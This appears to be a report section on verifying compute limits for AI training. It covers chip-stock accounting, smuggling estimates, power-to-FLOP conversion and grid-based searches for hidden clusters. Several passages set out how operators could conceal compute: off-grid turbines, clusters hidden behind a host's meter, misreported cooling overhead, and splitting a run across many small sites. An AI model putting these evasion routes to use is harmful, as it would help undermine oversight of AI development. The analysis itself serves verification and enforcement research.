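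Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, reasoning that AI hardware lasts for several years and most of the stock is less than two years old. An analyst who did subtract them should remove only those that belonged to untraced owners, because *T* already includes everything the listed companies ever bought.

The same is true of chips on their way to a buyer. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server maker, and installation can come weeks or months later. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, 65.5 per cent of the total. All makers therefore shipped about 4.5 million, as many as the entire remainder. If installation came a month after delivery, 1.5 million would be in transit at any time, perhaps 300,000 of them going to untraced owners. The sales figures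 exclude Nvidia's own inventory, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, so a verifier who started from factory output would have to subtract that too.

### An owner is not a site

Tracing a chip to Microsoft does not show which building, or even which country, it is in. Epoch AI does not try to locate the chips in its ownership data, and it attributes rented computing to the cloud company rather than the customer. OpenAI and Anthropic train some of the largest models but barely appear in the data, because they rent nearly all their chips.

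Counted by company, 4.5 million H100-equivalents are untraced. Counted by site, 17.2 million are untraced, because Koopmanschap and Barten place only 15 per cent, or about 3 million, at identified facilities. Epoch AI has since extended its map to 96 data centres with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. The largest sites on the map hold roughly 800 to 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that density, the 96 sites would hold 12 to 18 million, or 30 to 45 per cent of a world stock of about 40 million in autumn 2026. Older sites have fewer H100-equivalents per megawatt, so the true share is probably toward the bottom of that range.

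The limit on hidden compute depends on whether the verifier trusts the big companies. If they declare all their sites honestly, the limit is the remainder of 4.5 million chips. If one of them might run a secret site, the limit is the larger remainder, because the smaller one excludes chips already traced to that company. Both limits also assume that the production total is complete. Epoch AI covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which make the large majority of AI chips but not all.

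Even a reliable limit doesn't show whether anyone is hiding chips. A 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 3,200 H100s, so 4.5 million could supply 1,400 clusters of that size, or they could all be doing routine work for small cloud companies. The balance can rule out a hidden cluster of 10 million chips, but ruling out one of 3,200 from the balance alone would require a combined error below 0.016 per cent of the stock, which no estimate based on revenue and prices will achieve.

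### How many chips smugglers have moved

Some of the untraced chips were certainly diverted. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. This matches the central estimate of 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Those chips equal about 660,000 H100s in computing power because many were newer models. The newsletter ChinaTalk gives a similar number, 452,000, but in H100-equivalents rather than chips.

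| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. The first was to estimate how many chips left legitimate channels. Researchers added up the cases alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted this total for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

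The second route multiplies the number of vendors in China (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for chips that buyers import without a vendor. This gives 700,000 chips. The final estimate is a weighted combination of the results from both routes.

The agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because both routes rely on the same journalists and some chips probably appear in both. The three published estimates also share material. ChinaTalk started from the 2024 figure of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's vendor method. That method is rough. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces and inferred a stock of around 100,000 H100s from the quantities sellers advertised, data it called patchy and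 likely unreliable.

The least certain number in the estimate is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25 per cent and a range of 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimated total is the detected amount divided by this share, so lowering the share from 80 to 10 per cent multiplies the total by eight. Inspecting a random sample of declared buyers to measure how often their chips are missing would improve the estimate more than collecting more case files.

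### Three cases

In the largest prosecution, the Justice Department in 2026 charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with sending about $2.5 billion of Nvidia-based servers to a front company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that these servers held roughly 80,000 chips. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025, though prosecutors say most of the front company's orders went there. The Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the charges became public. Prosecutors also say the front company had no capacity to store or use the quantities it was buying. An inspector could have seen that on a visit, but the sales records would not have shown it.

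The Hao Global case is much smaller but better established. It ended in a plea deal covering 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. A cluster of that size could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in under six months.

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is the clearest example of the balance, although the evidence comes from reporters and has not been proved in court. Bloomberg found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites had found equipment equivalent to about 86,000, a difference of about 50,000. Some of those chips could have been in storage or on the way to a site, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. Unlike the global calculation, this case compares counts from two separate sources, customs records and site visits, so a mismatch can be evidence that chips are unaccounted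 for.

Trade statistics allow the same comparison between countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the Supermicro case's average of about $31,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to roughly 100,000 chips. This is a rough figure, because not every server holds AI chips and customs offices classify goods differently. The gap makes sense, however, because selling these chips is legal inside China, so an importer there has much less reason to falsify paperwork than an exporter in Malaysia.

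### Huang's testimony

NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang admitted for the first time, to the Senate on 3 December, that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China.

Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). Senators from both parties also questioned him about sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

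An admission against the company's commercial interest is good evidence that diversion happens, but it does little to narrow the range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI assumes that none of the smuggled chips came from the largest customers, since the known routes run through server makers and smaller Asian cloud companies. The smuggled chips would then all fall under "everyone else", making up about a fifth of the 3.4 million in that category by the median estimate and nearly half by the upper estimate. These chips are missing from American records, but a Chinese regulator might know where many of them are.

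### Chips that Western records never see

American and European verifiers have no sales records to check for Huawei's chips. Epoch AI infers Huawei's shipments from analysts' estimates and press reports, and assigns them all to Chinese companies as a group. It also assumes that Huawei sold every chip it made, but acknowledges that this may be wrong. Of the 1.1 million H100-equivalents in the Chinese row of the balance, about 400,000 are Nvidia chips bought legally, and most of the remaining 700,000 are Huawei's.

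The cross-check between dies and memory stacks also puts a ceiling on Huawei's output:

chips made ≤ min(working dies ÷ dies per chip, memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

High-bandwidth memory is Huawei's scarcest part, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's strongest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of an H100, and the company will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI expects that figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei has no foreign memory.

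The formula gives a ceiling only if the analyst knows about every source of parts. CSIS estimates that Huawei allegedly bought more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If each had half the performance of an H100, together they would equal more than a million H100s, although many have presumably gone into Ascend processors that Epoch AI already counts. A limit based on memory is more reliable against this kind of deception, unless Huawei also has a hidden stockpile of memory.

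Errors in estimates of Huawei's shipments hardly affect the world total but could matter a great deal for verification. Voronoi puts those shipments at 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world's. If the true figure were double, the extra chips would be enough for four clusters of 32,000, each able to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 90 days. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the SpaceX site Colossus 2, but more than twice what such a run needs.

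Customs data offer a partial check on the Chinese total. Epoch AI's newer dataset on chip imports suggests that about 10 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself. The ownership data give 5.5 per cent from official sources, or about 9 per cent with the median smuggling estimate added. The periods and methods differ, but the import-based estimate is higher, as smuggling would make it. The evidence on individual clusters is thinner. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese data as a lower bound because the dataset includes only verified systems.

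### The covert stock in AI 2040

The AI 2040 scenario, an imagined future in which governments agree to restrain AI development, illustrates how small the number of unaccounted-for chips would have to be. In one branch, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. By the arithmetic used for the thresholds, 500,000 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, more than the highest limit in any of the treaty proposals.

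The covert project's 500,000 H100-equivalents are a ninth of the 4.5 million untraced at the end of 2025, and fewer than Epoch AI's median estimate of the number already smuggled, so today's records could not rule the project out. If the total stock grew to 200 million in 2029 and 22 per cent were still untraced, that would be 44 million, 88 times the size of the project. To limit hidden compute to 500,000, a verifier would have to account for 99.75 per cent of all chips. The project would be harder to conceal from a power company, because it would draw about 500 megawatts at Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents.

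## Estimating compute from electricity use

A load of 500 megawatts would appear in a power company's records, and an analyst can convert it into chips and then into FLOP. The conversion is

*C* = *P* ÷ *h* ÷ *w* × *r* × *u* × *t*

where *C* is the total number of operations and *P* is the facility power. The overhead factor *h* is facility power divided by IT power, and *w* is the IT power each chip needs. The last three terms are the chip's peak rate in operations per second (*r*), the share of that peak that training achieves, called utilisation (*u*), and the time in seconds (*t*). The result is an upper limit, because it assumes that all the IT power feeds AI chips and that the chips spend the whole period on one training run.

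### From megawatts to FLOP

Some of a site's facility power goes to cooling, lighting and losses in the power supplies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses an overhead factor of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks have a combined 20.4 GW of facility power and 15.7 GW of IT power, a ratio of 1.3. At that ratio, a site with 100 MW of facility power delivers 77 MW to its computers.

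An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but its server also powers ordinary processors, memory and fans. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, divides Nvidia's rating of 10.2 kW for an eight-chip server by eight to get about 1.28 kW per chip. At a rounded 1.3 kW per chip, the 77 MW can run about 59,000 H100s.

An H100 has a peak rate of 989 TFLOP/s (989 × 10¹² operations a second) for 16-bit numbers. At the 40 per cent utilisation used earlier for the legal thresholds, the whole site performs about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, nearly twice the threshold in California's law.

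The same arithmetic gives the total electricity needed for a training run. On H100s, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 119 gigawatt-hours. Spreading the run over a year lowers the average load to under 14 MW but doesn't change the total. A year's electricity bills can therefore put an upper limit on the size of any run that year, even if nobody kept hourly readings.

### Power per chip

Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same power supports more H100-equivalents. The first, second and fourth rows below come from the ratings Parshall collected, and the third from figures SpaceX disclosed for its Colossus 2 site.

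| Hardware | Server power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|
| H100, eight-chip server | 1.28 kW |
| B200, air-cooled eight-chip server | 0.79 kW |
| GB200 servers at Colossus 2 | 0.76 kW |
| GB200, liquid-cooled four-chip server | 0.66 kW |

At 0.66 kW per H100-equivalent, the 100 MW site would hold about 117,000 H100-equivalents and perform 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, about twice the H100 figure. That is probably too high for a real site, because server ratings exclude separate network and storage equipment, for which Epoch AI adds 14 per cent. Colossus 2 as a whole needs about 0.85 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the 100 MW site would perform 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or one and a half times the H100 figure.

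Koopmanschap and Barten give a common rule of thumb of 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents. By these ratios, that is about right for a site with the newest chips, but a site with 10,000 H100s would need nearly 17 MW.

An electricity bill doesn't show which generation of chips a site uses. To estimate this, Epoch AI looks up which chips the site's owner was buying about three months before the building opened. For a Google site that started up in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two recent TPUs. This method requires knowing who owns the site, and an undeclared cluster might contain older chips bought second-hand.

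### The error budget

Analysts can easily confuse capacity with average use. The 1.3 kW figure is a rating, close to the most a server will draw. Parshall reports that the heaviest measured training jobs average at most 76 per cent of it, or about 1 kW per H100. If the 100 MW is a site's capacity, the estimate of 59,000 H100s is correct. If it is a metered average, the site could hold about 79,000, and dividing by the rating would miss a quarter of them. The gap can be larger for a whole site, since Epoch AI finds that average draw is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

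Four other factors stay uncertain even when the meter is accurate. The last column of the table below shows how far each could move the estimate up or down from the middle of its range.

| Factor | Low | High | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead, *h* | 1.1 | 1.5 | × or ÷ 1.17 |
| Power per H100-equivalent, *w* | 0.66 kW | 1.3 kW | × or ÷ 1.40 |
| Peak rate per H100-equivalent, *r* | 989 TFLOP/s | 1,979 TFLOP/s | × or ÷ 1.41 |
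| Utilisation, *u* | 30% | 50% | × or ÷ 1.29 |

The overhead range runs from about 1.09, Google's average in 2025, to slightly above 1.44, which Epoch AI cites as an average for data centres of 30 MW or more. The peak rate depends on numerical precision. An H100 performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit. Utilisation is the hardest factor to check from outside because it depends on how well the operator's software keeps the chips busy. Parshall also assumes 40 per cent utilisation, and the range in the table extends ten percentage points either side of that.

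If the four errors are unrelated, they combine to a factor of about 1.8 in either direction. If they all go the same way, the factor is 3. They are probably somewhat related, because a site with newer chips is also more likely to train in 8-bit. For the 100 MW site, a factor of 3 either way gives a range of 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, all of it above 10²⁶. This rough estimate can show that a large AI site could cross a legal threshold, but it is much less useful for a site that might fall just above or below one.

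Uncertainty about overhead matters more when the verifier is looking for a hidden cluster inside a declared data centre. Suppose a 100 MW site has an overhead factor of 1.2, but its operator reports 1.4. The difference is 12 MW of IT power, enough for about 9,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. The utility's meter would show the same total either way, so catching this would take separate meters on the cooling equipment and the computers.

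### A check against Colossus 2

Colossus 2 is a useful test because its owner, SpaceX, stated both the number of chips and the power in a securities filing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reports that the first cluster had about 110,000 GB200 chips and 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean server power. Adding 14 per cent gives 239 MW of IT power. The chips are equivalent to 278,000 H100s.

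An analyst who knew only the 239 MW figure would estimate 184,000 H100-equivalents by assuming 1.3 kW each, which is 34 per cent too low, or 362,000 by assuming 0.66 kW each, which is 30 per cent too high. Knowing the chip generation would remove most of the error.

By June 2026 the site had grown to an estimated 946 MW of IT power and 1.11 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI based these estimates on the filing and compared the power figure with imagery, which showed enough cooling equipment to support about 850 MW and enough gas turbines to support about 900 MW. Both are within about 10 per cent of the estimate, which is good evidence for the power figure. The chip count still relies on what the company reported, and no outsider has measured how many operations the chips perform.

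The conversion can also show that a chip count is too high. *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-project tracker Cleanview, puts roughly 550,000 chips at the site, while the clusters in the filing add up to about 440,000. At 1.9 kW of server power each, 550,000 chips would need about 1.2 GW of IT power and at least 1.4 GW for the whole site. Cleanview counted only 1.3 GW of turbine capacity. Some of the 550,000 chips may not have been installed or switched on yet.

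Estimates agree less closely for another large site, OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI found six estimates of its facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

### Where the electricity figures come from

Meters are the most accurate source. Parshall puts the error of common billing meters at 0.1 to 0.5 per cent and says that about 85 per cent of US commercial meters record use every hour or every 15 minutes. But a meter belongs to an account, which may cover a whole campus or one tenant of a shared building. The utility knows only who pays the bill, and that may be a landlord. Finding a small cluster among millions of meters is harder than estimating the size of one large load.

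Requests to connect to the grid come years earlier and are often public, but they only show what developers intend to build. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) estimates that 51 per cent of the giant projects proposed from 2021 to 2024 will never open or will shrink. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy wants continuous tracking of whether such projects enter service. The department wants this to help decide who pays for new power plants, but the records would also help a verifier. Projects that go ahead can also run late. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of facility power in February 2026, but the site was still well short of that in April and reached it by June.

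PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern states, is building something closer to a register. *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) reported in July that under the plan, large users could lose power during shortages. Federal regulators have since approved a requirement for utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more, according to a Taiwanese news summary, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). A site just under 50 MW could run nearly 30,000 H100s, almost enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The threat of losing power also gives operators an ordinary commercial reason to stay below the threshold.

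US data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and the application lists the number and size of the engines. Epoch AI uses these figures as a guide to peak power, but warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than a site's peak, and that this is increasingly the case at the largest AI sites. Local governments range from putting every document online to publishing nothing.

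#### Official energy surveys

The United States has no complete official count of data-centre electricity use. Laila Kearney of Reuters reported that the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, began an emergency survey of cryptocurrency mines in 2024 but halted it. In March 2026 the EIA started pilot surveys in three regions, where it had identified 196 companies running data centres (EIA 2026). It confirmed in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren that answering was voluntary.

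The EIA proposed a national survey of data centres on 27 November. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that Form EIA-872 would go each year to about 1,400 data centres with at least 1 MW of IT capacity, enough for about 770 H100s. The first survey would run in 2027 and cover the previous year. The notice does not state whether answers would be compulsory, and the public can comment until 26 January. 商傳媒 adds that Congress passed a bill on 1 December requiring the EIA to include computing loads in Form 861, its existing survey of utilities. That could be more useful for finding unknown sites, because utilities would supply the information instead of data centres.

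A verifier could not read individual answers to Form EIA-872, because the EIA would publish only totals, under a confidentiality law that also restricts such data to statistical use. The EIA can send the survey only to sites it already knows about, but the totals could still help show that others exist. If utilities reported supplying much more electricity to a state's data centres than the data centres reported using, some sites would be missing from the survey.

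The European Union has had a compulsory scheme for longer. Data centres with a power demand above 500 kW must report their energy performance, according to the European Commission. That threshold is low enough to cover a site with a few hundred H100s, but compliance has been poor. The first round covered about 770 facilities, or 36 per cent of those eligible, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. Total EU capacity was 12 GW in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *EU sets energy standards for data centres amid soaring power demand*. If the sites that failed to report held even a tenth of that, they could power about 700,000 H100s.

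Poor compliance has innocent causes. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* reports that many operators lacked sufficient or accurate data. A missing report is therefore weak evidence of concealment while most of the industry is also failing to report. The Commission keeps site-level figures confidential (Uptime Institute, 2025), and its public dashboard gives only aggregates. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) reports that confidentiality concerns damaged the second round of reporting as well. The Netherlands published its data more openly than any other member state, which exposed how unreliable some of the figures were.

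### On-site generation

Cleanview reports that in May 2026 Colossus 2 had no grid power and ran entirely on gas turbines at a former power station across the state border in Mississippi, so none of its electricity passed through a utility's meter. Koopmanschap and Barten regard off-grid power as a relatively easy way to avoid power monitoring at any scale, and they note that policies encouraging data centres to supply their own power may make it normal. In that case, being off-grid would not by itself make a site look suspicious.

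But many other records documented the turbines. Mississippi's environmental regulator issued an air permit for 41 permanent generators, and campaign groups sued over the temporary ones. SpaceX's securities filing disclosed an agreement to buy about $2 billion of mobile turbines. The company that rents turbines to the site had committed two-thirds of its order book to the site.

Counts of the turbines differed. The groups that sued in April 2026 believed there were 33. The regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. Some of the difference arose because workers were adding turbines throughout the spring. Mississippi treated trailer-mounted units as exempt from permits for up to a year, so none of the running turbines would have appeared in a permit file. At the older Colossus 1 site, the permit covered 15 turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35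 at the peak.

A large industrial plant with its own power station could also divert some of its electricity to AI chips. Parshall considers a plant that diverts a fifth of its electricity to run a 32 MW cluster. The plant would have to sell less power to the grid or make less of its product. The grid operator meters those sales, US power plants report their generation to the EIA, and lost production appears in industrial statistics and emissions reports. For example, smelting a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours, so diverting 32 MW from a smelter for a year would reduce its output by about 20,000 tonnes.

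These checks work best on big sites in countries with public records. Each of the smaller turbines at Colossus is rated at about 16.5 MW, three times what an H100 cluster needs to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in 90 days. Running one such turbine would require one fuel contract and perhaps one permit. A government hiding its own project could also keep those documents secret, and a foreign verifier would then have only the equipment and heat visible from above.

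### Other loads of the same size

The conversion formula produces a compute estimate for any electrical load, even at a site with no AI chips. Many such sites draw tens or hundreds of megawatts day and night.

| Type of site | Number | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| US cryptocurrency mines | 137 | 10,275 MW capacity |
| Large US data centres | 403 | 82 TWh a year, an average of 9,400 MW |
| Data centres above 10 MW, worldwide | 335–1,325 | At least 10 MW each |
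| Very large US industrial sites | About 50 | Average of 150 MW or more each |
| AI data centres tracked by Epoch AI, worldwide | 99 | 20,400 MW capacity |

The mining figures come from the EIA. Koopmanschap and Barten cite them along with the worldwide range. Pilz and Heim estimated that range in *Compute at Scale* (2023) and said it was probably an undercount because it was missing in-house company data centres and Chinese facilities. Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon's electricity use to about* (2026) gives the Harvard-led estimate for the 403 US data centres, some of which run AI. Parshall counted the industrial sites, which include refineries, steel mills, metal smelters and chip factories.

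Judging sites only by how much power they use can be badly misleading, as cryptocurrency mines show. An analyst who mistook all 137 mines for H100 clusters would conclude that they held about 6 million chips, more than the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that records could not trace at the end of 2025. The average mine has a capacity of 75 MW. If there were one undeclared AI site of that size among them, the verifier would have 138 candidates and could not tell from electricity records which was the AI site. A mine's owner could also replace the mining machines with AI chips and keep the same grid connection.

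Industrial sites are easier to rule out, because a verifier can compare their electricity use with the amount of metal or chemicals they sell. That comparison does not work for an ordinary data centre. The 403 data centres in the Harvard-led study average about 23 MW each, enough for some 14,000 H100s, and they have the same servers, cooling and backup generators that an AI site would need. Changes in load over seconds or minutes may help identify training, but monthly bills and annual surveys average them out.

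## Searching the grid for small hidden loads

Finding an unknown small cluster from electricity records is harder than estimating the size of a known site, because the search has to start with millions of meters. Parshall worked out how such a search might go in the United States. The test case is 16 H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues' treaty would leave unmonitored. To train a large model on clusters this small, a developer would have to divide the work among many of them.

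Sixteen H100s draw about 16 kW. Parshall adds 60 per cent for cooling, for a total of 26 kW, about what 20 average American households use. A private house with that load would probably need a second air-conditioning unit running all year. The search can therefore concentrate on commercial and industrial customers, who have nearly 22 million meters.

### How an energy balance works

Power stations send electricity along high-voltage transmission lines to substations, which lower the voltage and split the power among smaller lines. The last substation on the route supplies several feeders, the lines that run through neighbourhoods. The United States has roughly 200,000 feeders, each with three wires, called phases, that share the load. A small transformer on a pole or a concrete pad lowers the voltage again just before the customer's meter.

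A hidden cluster is easier to notice near the customer than further up the grid. It could overload a transformer built for a few houses, but it would add only about 1 per cent to the peak load on one phase of a typical feeder and about 0.1 per cent to the load on a 115,000-volt line.

Because energy is conserved, the readings at different levels should add up. An energy balance checks whether they do:

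*unrecorded energy* = *energy sent* − *energy metered* − *losses*

Suppose a feeder delivers 2,200 megawatt-hours in a month, its customers' meters record 2,071, and engineers expect wires and transformers to lose 110 as heat. The remaining 19 megawatt-hours equals an average load of 26 kW over the month, about what one 16-chip cluster draws.

This method works only if the loss estimate is very accurate. Parshall cites a study of British smart meters in which half-hourly readings led engineers to underestimate losses by 9 to 24 per cent, or 0.4 to 1 per cent of the energy supplied. On the example feeder that is 9 to 22 megawatt-hours, so the error could be as large as the hidden load. A balance around one neighbourhood transformer is more sensitive because less energy passes through it. China's State Grid already flags transformers that lose more than 7 per cent in a month.

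An energy balance also finds only electricity that nobody is paying for. If a cluster has its own meter or sits behind the meter of a larger business, its consumption is counted as both supplied and billed, so it cancels out. A utility would have to find a separately metered cluster from the customer's meter readings, and one behind a business's meter by visiting the site.

### Measurements at Caltech

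Engineers can avoid much of the uncertainty about losses by looking for a sudden change instead of a steady gap. Parshall tested this on one-second readings from the Caltech campus. Readings from two meters, one on each side of a transformer, differed by no more than about 0.02 per cent of the load, so a 26 kW jump was around 100 times as large as that difference.

The main difficulty is that other equipment also switches on and off. On a part of the campus network carrying about 1 MW, ordinary use produced a jump of 30 to 53 kW about once a day. At night, a 26 kW step like the cluster's was seven or eight times the typical fluctuation, but only 1.3 to 1.4 times the largest ordinary jumps. Subtracting the readings of the buildings downstream reduced the typical daytime fluctuation to 3.6–5.3 kW, but the largest daily jumps were still 19 to 24 kW, close to the cluster's 26 kW.

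Parshall also added simulated clusters to the recordings to test whether a detector would notice them starting up. At the main supply to a single building, it caught at least 98 per cent of start-ups with no more than 2.5 false alarms a week. On a campus section with roughly five times the capacity, a more sensitive setting caught about a fifth of start-ups in March and summer, and none in winter. At the supply to the whole campus, the detector did no better than chance. These figures are for all three phases read together, and a cluster wired to a single phase was easier to find.

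Hidden loads would be harder to find on a utility feeder than on the campus. A feeder may serve more than a thousand customers, with meters that record every 15 minutes or every hour and clocks that are slightly out of sync. Nobody has published a measurement of the smallest hidden load a utility can find this way. A cluster that was already running when monitoring began would also look like part of the normal load until it stopped.

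### A cluster on its own meter

An operator who rents a commercial unit and pays the electricity bill is the easiest to find. Parshall estimates that about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States draw more than 25 kW on average. Their load factor is typically around 0.5, compared with nearly 1 for a cluster in constant use.

In a set of 796 real buildings averaging at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. A government model of the national building stock contains almost no such buildings, though Parshall considers its load profiles too uneven. If the measured share of 0.8 per cent held for all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have about 7,500 to check, which is manageable. But the sample consists mostly of university and public buildings, and a 16-chip cluster draws on average only half as much power as the smallest building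 in it. Buildings with steady loads, such as cold stores and telephone exchanges, may be much more common among smaller customers.

Running the chips for only half the day would make the load look more ordinary, but the operator would need twice as many chips to do the same work in the same time.

### A cluster behind someone else's meter

A cluster that shares a meter with a factory or hospital may not raise the host's electricity bill enough for anyone to notice. Parshall assumes that a cluster can hide this way if the host's average load is at least five times its own. By that measure, a 16-chip cluster could hide at any site that averages 128 kW or more, and the United States has about 235,000 of these. Grid data cannot narrow the list further, so inspectors have to visit some of the sites at random.

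Random inspection works better than the size of that list suggests, because a large training run needs many sites and inspectors need to find only one. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over two years takes 131 sites of 16 chips. If inspectors make 2,649 visits a year, they reach 5,298 of the 235,000 candidates in that time, or 2.25 per cent. Each site then has a 97.75 per cent chance of escaping, and the chance that all of them escape is

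0.9775¹³¹ ≈ 0.05

The inspectors therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. More generally, the number of visits *k* is

*k* = *N* × [1 − (1 − *g*)^(1/*S*)] ÷ *d*

where *N* is the number of candidate hosts, *S* the number of hidden sites, *g* the desired chance of finding at least one, and *d* the chance that a visit to the right host succeeds. The formula holds as long as *k* is no larger than *N*.

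The table shows Parshall's results for a 95 per cent chance of detection within two years, assuming inspectors never miss a cluster they visit. In the last column, inspectors don't know the size of the clusters and have to allow for small ones inside very large hosts.

| Training run (FLOP) | 16 chips per site | 128 chips per site | 2,048 chips per site | Size unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 24,112 visits a year (13 sites) | 8,239 (2 sites) | 329 (1 site) | 39,966 |
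| 10²⁶ | 2,649 (131 sites) | 1,627 (18 sites) | 329 (1 site) | 6,748 |
| 10²⁷ | 267 (1,313 sites) | 181 (174 sites) | 77 (12 sites) | 804 |

The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, makes about 30,000 inspections a year, and most of the figures in the table are well below that. The exception is a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which needs so few sites that inspectors would have to visit a large share of the candidates. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level Scher and colleagues would prohibit, would need only two 16-chip sites, and by the same formula, catching them would take about 91,000 visits a year. Random inspection therefore works well against the largest runs but is a poor way to enforce the lowest proposed limit.

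Parshall uses the H100's speed for 8-bit numbers in these calculations, which favours the evader. At the 16-bit speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need twice as many sites, and inspectors would need about half as many inspections.

Two other assumptions favour the inspector. The first is that visits never fail. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, and about 116,000 commercial buildings already have a data-centre room, so an inspector could easily overlook the servers. If only half of visits to the right host succeed, finding the 10²⁶ run requires 5,297 inspections a year instead of 2,649. Repeat visits may not help much either, since a second inspector could miss the servers for the same reason as the first.

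The second assumption is that a cluster using more than a fifth of its host's electricity always gets noticed. Parshall tested a simple screen that flags any customer whose monthly use rises by at least 20 per cent and stays up for six months. It missed 17 to 26 per cent of clusters in smaller hosts, and returning those hosts to the pool for random inspection nearly doubles the number of inspections required. When neither assumption holds, catching the 10²⁶ run takes roughly 10,000 inspections a year, and catching the 10²⁵ run takes more than 90,000.

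That screen also gave false alarms on 17 of 804 meters (2 per cent) when no cluster was added. It would have to cover close to a million accounts, so the same rate would give about 20,000 false alarms. The inspection table counts only random visits, so following up these alarms would add to its total. Utilities could probably explain many of the alarms from their own records, which might show a new tenant or an extension to the building.

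### When detection deters

How high the chance of detection should be depends on what the evader stands to gain and lose. In the standard model Parshall uses, a rational operator cheats only if

*P* × *penalty* < (1 − *P*) × *gain*

which is the same as

*P* < *gain* ÷ (*gain* + *penalty*)

where *P* is the chance of being caught. If the gain equals the penalty, a detection probability of 50 per cent is enough to deter. A 95 per cent chance deters anyone who values success at less than 19 times the penalty, and a 99 per cent chance raises that to 99 times. Going from 95 to 99 per cent takes only about 1.4 times as many inspections, so a government that thinks a frontier model is extremely valuable to an evader should probably pay for the higher figure.

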